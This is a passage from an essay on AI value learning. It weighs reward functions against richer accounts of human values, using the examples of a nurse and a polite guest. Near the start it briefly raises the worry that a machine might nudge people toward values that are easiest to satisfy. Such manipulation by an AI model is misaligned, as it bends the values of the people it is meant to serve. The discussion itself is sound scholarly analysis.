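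This definition helps explain how values change, but Sotala says it is not yet specific enough to produce new predictions. It also seems to fit sympathy better than commitment, since a nurse who hates staying late may still think she ought to. Sotala could reply that she feels bad about leaving. A more worrying suggestion is that a machine might nudge people towards whichever values are easiest to satisfy, if their existing values allow it. That condition offers little protection if the machine has already influenced what people approve of, as in Spizzirri's example of the user who grows attached to an assistant.

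### What a reward function can still do

Defenders of reward functions can answer several of these objections by describing the options more fully. For the polite guest, taking the medium apple when it is the biggest is a different option from taking it when there is a bigger one. If these options have different scores, her choices are consistent. The description of the nurse's situation can likewise include her promise. For preferences that extend over time, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to *reward machines*, which add a small memory of what has happened so far and change the reward accordingly.

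However, the more a reward function can take into account, the more explanations fit the same choices, including useless ones like the greedy explanation of the man with the umbrella. To rule those out, somebody has to decide in advance that the size of the other apples matters to the guest and the colour of the plate does not. Making that decision requires some knowledge of her manners or aims, which is Sen's point about consistency.

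Another defence is that what people say is also behaviour. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that only choices should count as evidence in economics. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that other sciences have often gained new kinds of evidence, and that there is no principled reason to exclude what people say. They also distinguish the evidence for a theory from what the theory is about. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots to learn how people lived. Similarly, two theories about the nurse could predict exactly the same choices but differ on why she stays, which is a question of fact.

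A machine could therefore ask her, although her answer may be wrong. Sotala cites research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which people immediately condemned an act in a story, then gave reasons the story had already ruled out. The nurse might say she stays from a sense of duty when she is really afraid of her manager. If she goes home whenever the manager is away, the machine has reason to doubt her answer. Asking and watching work better together than either alone, but the machine must still work out which answers to believe.

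For some purposes, the machine doesn't need to learn the reason for a choice. A program that plans next week's shifts may only need a good estimate of how often the nurse stays late. This is narrow value learning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale.

The estimate may fail if the hospital stops paying overtime or replaces the manager. De Font-Reaulx points out that the more outcomes an AI can influence, the more of people's values it has to represent accurately. A program that only fills in the rota does not have to represent the nurse's reasons for staying, but one that also sets pay and chooses managers does.
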